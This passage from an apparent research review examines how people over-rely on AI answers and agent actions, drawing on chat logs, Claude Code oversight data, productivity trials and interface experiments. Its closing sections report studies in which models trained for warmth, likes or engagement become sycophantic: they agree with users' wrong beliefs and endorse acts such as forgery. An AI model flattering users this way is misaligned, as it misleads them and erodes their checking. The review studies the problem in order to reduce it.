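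| Feature of the answer | Checks relative to acceptances | Challenges relative to acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Declined part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contained a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Stated its limitations | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggested checking or seeking confirmation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expressed confidence | 0.96 (no clear difference) | 1.08 |

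Users questioned hedged answers only slightly more than other answers, though many designers hope hedging will make users more careful. When asking for technical help, users checked hedged answers a little more but challenged them less. The results for confident wording conflict. Users challenged confidently worded answers slightly more overall, but when the researchers analysed 11 models separately, users questioned such answers less with six models and more with none.

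These are weak associations. The features of an answer predicted the user's response with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59.

Users often had little they could check. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as invoking research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% of all answers contained a web address. About two-thirds of the flags were correct, so the real share invoking an authority may be closer to 21%. The saved records also leave out some sources that users saw on screen.

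Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This tenth included 14% of the conversations that began with a technical problem and 5% of those that began with a writing task. Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this gap reflects differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, the estimates range from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 8, depending on the method, so questioning one answer seems to make a user only slightly warier of the next, if at all. The share of answers that users questioned stayed roughly level from the beginning of a conversation to the end, so they did not visibly become less wary.

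#### Stronger models drew more questions

Users in these logs questioned newer models' answers more often, the opposite of what we would expect if people check a better AI less, as the formal models predict. WildChat users questioned 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a later version of GPT-4o. In ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations, users questioned 37.6% of the answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and 32.5% of those from other models. After adjusting for topic and other differences, the odds of a question were 31% higher with reasoning models.

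This is weak evidence against the prediction, because users were not randomly assigned to models. People may have taken harder problems to the stronger models, and they may have learned more about chatbots' mistakes by the time those models appeared. Reasoning models also expressed uncertainty in more of their answers (47% compared with 37%). The logs cannot show whether the same user would have questioned the same answer more or less if it had come from a weaker model.

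#### Documents and code

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* counts whole conversations instead of single replies. In 9,830 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%. These figures are lower than the 28.7% above, although users have more chances to object in a whole conversation. Anthropic's categories are probably narrower, since they cover checking "facts and claims that matter" and objecting when the reasoning does not hold up.

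Claude produced something such as a document or program in about an eighth of the conversations. In these, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*. The difference in fact-checking implies that users checked facts in roughly 5.5% of these conversations and 9% of the others.

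Polish may well discourage checking, as the headline suggests, or users may be checking outside the chat, where the log would not record it. They can test a program by running it, and can read a document closely after closing the chat.

### Supervising an agent

AI agents can take actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as answer questions. A user can over-rely on an agent by letting it do something harmful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require users' approval before each action by default, so its records show how closely people supervised it.

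Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people gave an AI agent more freedom as they gained experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

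Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and intervening rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean more oversight. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, which does not count as an interruption, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be enthusiasts who trusted the agent more from the start.

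People may also hand over more work without any improvement in the model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause. Other possible causes include growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product around the model.

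#### Approvals that became a habit

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they did not approve everything automatically. But users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, while they have little to disagree with in most single commands.

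Anthropic measured over-reliance more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, which amounts to a wrong-advice acceptance rate of about 86%. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

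This looks like the complacency that engineers described in people who monitor reliable machines, but the pattern could also arise because testers who click through requests without reading them reach their fiftieth sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

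#### Earned trust or over-reliance?

Anthropic staff interrupted Claude Code less as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Whether such a fall is a good sign depends on how many errors the agent made. Suppose it made nine errors per session in August and each intervention corrected one, which means staff caught 60% of them. If it made 5.5 in December, staff still caught 60% and intervened less only because it made fewer errors, but if it still made nine, they caught only 37%.

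The higher success rate favours the first explanation, earned trust. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded, so an error that both the user and Claude missed could count as a success. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions come from all sessions. Claude may have reduced the need to interrupt by asking questions. Across Claude Code's users, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

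A developer could settle the matter by having experts review a random sample of finished sessions and count the errors users had let through. Programming is well suited to this because people can test the code. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's work in law or medicine may take considerable effort.

### Developers who thought AI made them faster

People may also over-rely on AI by giving it work they could do faster themselves. In 2025 METR tested this in a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

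Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error about 2% to 40%), but the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. A task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but about 149 by the developers' own estimate. They could see how long a task took with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken without it, which may be why they did not learn from experience that their estimates were wrong.

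People also overestimate how much time AI saves on short tasks. In experiments on everyday requests such as simple sums and summaries, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *The efficiency-gain illusion*) found that people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. People who had just been required to use AI then chose it for 44.5% of easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had just worked alone. Using AI may therefore encourage further use even where it saves no time.

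METR's trial shows that developers misjudged how the tool affected their speed, which could lead them to use it too much. But the trial did not measure how often they accepted faulty code, and a slower method may still save effort.

#### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment later in 2025 to see whether better tools had changed the result of its first trial. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from that trial, with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

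The experiment required developers to do some tasks without AI, which many were no longer willing to do. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that presented the 18% figure as a finding and says developers have become so reliant on AI that they refuse to work without it. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, but that the gain could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the data. If the developers who gained most were the most likely to refuse, the experiment underestimated the benefit.

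The developers who refused may have become dependent on AI, or they may have correctly learned how much time it saved them. They might also have misjudged the time saved, as developers did in the first trial. METR could not test this on the tasks that developers withheld, because nobody measured how long those tasks took without AI. Some developers reported very large gains, but the first trial had shown that such reports can be far from the truth.

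### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover workers whose conversations researchers can't read, and checking that logs don't record. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers how they used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

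This fits the idea that trust leads people to check less, but self-reports don't directly measure critical thinking. One worker may remember skimming a document as reviewing it, while another may report little critical thought because the task needed little. The cause could also run either way. People may check less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it because they have checked it many times and found few errors.

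People also misjudge how often they turn to AI. Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would use AI for a set of simple tasks, and they said yes for 33% of the tasks. Another group, who did the tasks, used it for 47%. On the easiest versions, people predicted 20% and actual use was 38%. A survey that asked people how they would handle such tasks would therefore have understated their reliance.

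In 2026, METR surveyed people about how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work. It warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and it treats surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. Surveys are more reliable for simple facts, such as whether someone's employer provides an AI tool, than for estimates of what would have happened without the tool.

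### Counting incidents

Incident reports show that over-reliance does real harm. In one early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge in New York sanctioned them in 2023. Experiments rarely produce such consequences. A detailed incident report can also show how the error got past everyone who might have caught it.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases of over-reliance among 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. They used three language models to classify each report, based on its title and description, by whether people had relied on an AI without adequate checking or supervision. They instructed the models to exclude simple technical failures and scams in which victims did not know they were dealing with AI. They counted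 an incident only if all three models classified it as over-reliance, which gave 147 incidents, or 11%. The number per year has risen as AI has spread, and over-reliance has persisted as a share of all reported incidents.

The classification is rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets matched on 78. According to the published rates, the researcher and the models both identified over-reliance in 26 incidents, and each identified it in 11 that the other did not. If the researcher was right and the same rates held for the whole database, about 100 of the 147 cases were genuine and the models missed roughly 200 more. This projection is uncertain because the paper says the models had labelled half the sample as over-reliance but reports a figure of 37%. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends.

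A perfect classification would still not show whether people are becoming less careful. The number of reported incidents depends on four things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × error rate × share of errors accepted × share of accepted errors reported

A rise in any one of these can increase the count, even if the others fall. Suppose, for example, that lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, that 1% contain an invented citation, and that courts and opponents expose half of those. The public count is 50. The next year lawyers file 100,000 such briefs and only 0.3% contain an invented citation, but opponents have learned to check and expose 80% of them. The count rises to 240, although the share of briefs with an invented citation has fallen by 70%.

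Switching from the number of over-reliance incidents to their share does not solve the problem, because the share also depends on how many other incidents are in the database. A wave of deepfake scams would lower the share and make over-reliance look less important, even if users were no more careful than before.

Incident reports also over-represent errors that somebody can prove. An invented citation is easy to expose because an opposing lawyer can look it up and has a reason to. Bad advice about a marriage may never reach a database, and the person who followed it may never learn that it was bad. To estimate how common invented citations are in court filings, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of briefs, including those nobody had complained about, and ask the lawyers which briefs they had written with AI.

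## Trials of ways to make users more sceptical

A good remedy makes users reject more of an AI's wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones, which is harder than making them reject more of both. The payments and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment did this, but most products cannot pay users for accuracy or tell them afterwards which answers were right. Researchers have therefore mostly tested changes to what users see and how quickly they can accept an answer.

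### Confidence scores

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it marks 90% are correct. Suppose an AI marks 100 answers at 90% and another 100 at 60%, and the user alone would get 70% of each set right. If the scores are calibrated, a user who follows the AI on the first set and their own judgement on the second gets 90 + 70 = 160 right. If the AI is instead right 75% of the time on both sets, the same strategy gets 75 + 70 = 145 right, while following the AI throughout would get 150. If an AI marks every answer 75% and is right 75% of the time, its scores are calibrated but don't help the user choose which answers to doubt.

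In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. When the label fitted the advice (high for right, low for wrong), people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

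People followed the AI's advice more often when it had a high-confidence label than when it had a low one, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers' index of automation bias compares how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. It was 0.46 when the wrong advice had a high-confidence label and 0.14 when it had a low one. But a low label on right advice also discouraged people from correcting their own mistakes. Those who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the AI's right one, whereas with a high label they usually switched.

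The 20-point gain is probably more than a real product could achieve. The "calibrated" labels in this experiment matched the outcome every time, while a real system with calibrated scores would still assign high confidence to some wrong answers. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

Real models' confidence scores have been much less useful. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players gave their own answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's score was little better than chance at showing who was right. For example, when asked for the element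 midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

Even a calibrated confidence score deserves less weight when a knowledgeable person disagrees with the AI's answer. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, while an expert gets 80 of the same questions right and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree on 26 questions, and the AI would be right on 18 of those, or 69%.

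### Marking the doubtful parts

A single score does not show which part of a long answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty in a study of 192 people answering difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of them were wrong.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
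|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays clearly improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more overall, perhaps because the unhighlighted words looked confirmed. The highlighting reflected how likely the model had been to choose each word, which is a poor guide to truth. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would also fit, and a false statement can be made up of predictable words. People checked less with the step-by-step display, opening links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. Some may have felt that the checking had already been done.

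An older experiment had a better result. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), highlighting based on a model's confidence raised people's accuracy from 26% to between 53% and 58% on a comparison the model tended to get wrong, while accuracy on two routine tasks stayed high. This meets the standard for a good remedy, but the experiment included only one difficult task.

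Designers can also have a system express uncertainty in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those introduced with "I am certain it's". They relied less on "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) than on "I would answer it's" (68%), so a phrase that sounds confident can convey doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which the more human-like wording "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

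Reacting strongly to hedges helps users only if the hedges appear in answers that are wrong. In the chat logs described earlier, reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 47% of their answers. If far fewer than 47% were wrong, most of the hedged answers were right, and users had reason to pay little attention to the hedges. Another approach is to show several answers to the same question so that users can see where they differ. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tried showing 19 people ten answers at once and found no statistically significant effects on trust (*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*).

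### Explanations and sources

Explanations let people inspect an AI's reasoning, but they also make its answers more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared AI answers. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
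|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Adding an explanation made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. Adding sources without an explanation met the standard, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

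Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, though, despite having four chances. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not open them. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to open them. Even people who opened a source usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

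Some participants took the links as a sign of quality without reading them, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. Judging answers by whether they had links worked reasonably well in this experiment, but it would fail with a product that attached links to everything. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

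Contradictory explanations helped users reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. If better models contradict themselves less, their explanations will give users fewer such clues while remaining just as persuasive.

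Explanations can still help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking a completed sudoku takes less effort than solving it, but this is usually not true of a plausible paragraph about a medical question. The result fits the formal models described earlier, in which people check more when checking takes less effort.

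### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people about to accept advice automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea from medicine and aviation to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. The others had to click to see it, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds.

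Forcing reduced over-reliance on the first part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 48% of people's choices followed it with forcing, compared with 64% without. People chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without, but people with no AI did so 49% of the time on the same questions. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant.

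Accuracy across all the questions did not improve. When the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing led people to reject some good advice.

Forcing also demands more effort from users and makes them like the system less. Participants rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Across the experiment, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

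Newer designs require users to answer questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people using AI for writing tasks. Before they could review a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, while combining the exercises brought no clear advantage. But users thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that relied on users' opinions would probably have chosen the less effective design.

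### Adapting to the user's trust

Constantly interrupting every user wastes effort on those who are already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested help that changes with the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, 30 each. After each one, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10.

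Doctors' trust in the AI was closely related to their mistakes. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when a user's trust fell below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. The reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. The combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice also fell, so users were not simply rejecting all advice. Showing the reasons for doubt every time was less effective, perhaps because users stopped reading them closely. Forcing a ten-second pause when trust was high also helped.

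The method also worked with a real language model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. When the user and the AI had initially disagreed, users with high trust accepted 42% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 56%. Users with low trust rejected 44% of its right answers instead of 65%.

These experiments were small, with 20 to 30 people in each group. Ordinary chatbot users also don't rate their trust after each answer or learn which answers were right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of the interaction, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings, and it was poor at detecting very high or very low trust. High trust may also be justified when an AI is very accurate, and constantly giving people reasons to doubt it could then make their decisions worse.

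### Teaching people about AI

Knowing about AI in general may not help people judge when to doubt a particular system. In the Aalto research described earlier, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. Ventura and colleagues tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it, and the scores did not predict how much people trusted the skin-lesion system. A general readiness to trust AI was a better predictor. The test had only five questions and measured knowledge imprecisely, so it may have missed a real effect. The study also measured trust, not reliance.

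In the same study, the set of cases that people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while how the researchers introduced the system explained only about 3% more. The effect of the cases could be because the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, rather than because people learned from them. A person who rated every prediction at 70 would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and badly calibrated on one where it was 50% accurate.

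Knowing a particular AI's weaknesses seems more useful. In the trivia tournaments, teams could mute an AI to stop it from answering for them. They did this more often on subjects where the AIs did poorly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. The error rate on questions that players answered with AI advice fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But the subjects also changed between rounds, and the players were experts who could watch the AIs succeed and fail. To test whether lessons could teach ordinary users as much, researchers would have to assign the lessons at random and then count the right and wrong AI answers people accept.

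### When errors become rare

The best way to reduce over-reliance can change as AI improves. The table shows how often users' final answers would be right with AIs of different accuracy, if users accepted the AI's answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured.

| What came with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
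| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

Showing sources alone works best when the AI is wrong half the time. Above about 57% accuracy, adding an explanation works better, because the extra right answers people accept outweigh the extra errors they accept. At 99% accuracy, nearly all the remaining mistakes come from people rejecting good advice. In reality, people would probably trust such an accurate AI more than these rates imply, and some accepted errors do far more harm than a rejected right answer.

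Cognitive forcing can also make users reject correct suggestions. In the experiment with meals, it led to about 19 more correct choices per 100 wrong AI suggestions, but about 5 fewer per 100 right ones. At those rates, it would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With a highly accurate AI, forcing makes more sense if it is used only when an error would be serious or there is a specific reason to suspect one.

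A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes gives users no reason to doubt a particular answer, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers despite these notices, and the warning icon that Liao and Sundar tested did not reduce trust by itself.

Warnings on particular answers are more informative, but they become harder to get right as errors become rarer. Suppose a detector flags 80% of an AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 160 wrong answers and 40 right ones, so 80% of its warnings are justified. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 8 of them and about 50 right answers, so only about 14% of its warnings are justified. Users might then learn to ignore the warnings, as operators did with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. To make 80% of the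 warnings justified again, the detector would have to flag only about 0.2% of right answers.

Better models might achieve this if they make fewer errors and also get better at recognising the ones they make. The poor confidence scores in the trivia and medical experiments came from models well behind today's, so they do not show whether current models could do it. Developers could test a current model on the questions its users ask, measuring what share of the answers it flags are wrong. If half the answers in the test set were wrong, the warnings would look far more reliable than users would find them.

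## What training for warmth, approval and retention does to a model

Companies affect over-reliance through how they train the model, as well as through the warnings and pauses they show users. Training that rewards warmth or approval can make a model less accurate while making people trust it more.

### From users' reactions to a changed model

To train on users' behaviour, a company records a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a further message or a visit the next day. As in training on raters' preferences, it then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that reaction. The company can use the predictions to pick the best of several draft replies, to adjust the chatbot through reinforcement learning, or to decide which new version to release. Each use shifts the product towards whatever produces that reaction.

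Training for likes rewards accuracy only as far as it changes how users react. In an invented example, users are right in 80 of 100 conversations and wrong in 20. They like 50% of replies that agree with them and 30% of replies that correct them. A model that always tells the truth gets 40 + 6 = 46 likes. A model that always agrees gets 50, so training favours it, although it is wrong in 20 conversations. It gets more likes because users rate the reply before they discover the error. If more than 40% of the misled users discovered the error before rating and withheld their likes, the truthful model would get more.

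*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this process at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. A small language model drafted four replies to each message, and a reward model selected which one to show. The company tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares each with using no reward model.

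| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user would continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so avoiding disappointing replies seems to have retained more people than prolonging the chat did. The tests did not measure accuracy, which matters less in a conversation with a fictional character than in one about medication.

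Meta later tried a similar method on its general assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to get more heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They also rewarded helpfulness and safety, as scored by models trained on experts' ratings. In a live test, the version trained hardest for Love reactions received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version trained less hard for them received 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

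The main change was a more cheerful tone. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it could hardly have encouraged accuracy. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the training had the unwanted effect of making the most heavily trained version use the word "bye" about four times as often as the original. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were not leaving. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training for approval can therefore shorten conversations, even though flattery and engagement often go together.

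Training a model too hard on a reward can also fail by the company's own standard. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The eighth scored unusually well with the reward model, but engagement on the same measure fell by 2.9%. Users' reactions were so noisy that the team relied mainly on paid annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging.

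Over the project, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Some of the extra engagement may therefore have come from the product becoming more useful. The tests compared whole versions, so they cannot separate this effect from that of changes in style.

### Training a model to be warm

A company can also train for warmth without recording any user's reaction. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies and tested it on questions with known answers.

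| Questions | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's summary gives a higher range, of 10 to 30 points.

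Warm models did worst when a user seemed to want comfort or agreement. Warmth training added 11 percentage points to the error rate when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. If a sad user says the Earth is flat, for example, a warm model might sympathize and agree.

Further training of any kind might have made the models less accurate, so the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7 points higher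 after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the association from human writing, in which people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. If so, training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might weaken it.

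The accuracy tests involved no users, so they show only that warm models make more errors. The earlier experiment with warm and neutral versions of the same answers suggested that people also accept more errors from a warm chatbot, and the two effects would multiply. Suppose a neutral model is wrong 20% of the time and users accept half of its errors. Users would then accept a wrong answer 10% of the time. If warmth training raised the error rate to 27% and the warm manner raised acceptance of errors to 67%, users would accept a wrong answer about 18% of the time. These figures come from different models and questions, so this is only an illustration.

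### Why people come back to a model that takes their side

A model can also flatter people by approving of what they have done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 11,587 personal questions and statements, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average in percentage points over three kinds of material:

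- On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had chosen only posts where the forum's verdict went against the writer, so the human rate was 0% by design.
- On statements about deception, forgery and other harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

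The first and third rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. The typical model took a side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. That is much less than 47%, but still a lot for acts such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people's judgement, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a conflict where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. The table compares people who got the flattering replies with those who got the critical ones.

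| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The experiments with imagined conflicts come closest to measuring over-reliance, because the flattering reply contradicted an independent verdict. In the live conversations, some people may have been right, and the critical chatbot may have talked them out of a sound opinion. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

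Whether the reply took people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. A warm, human-like style did not change either, and neither did telling people that a person had written the reply, although this made them trust it more.

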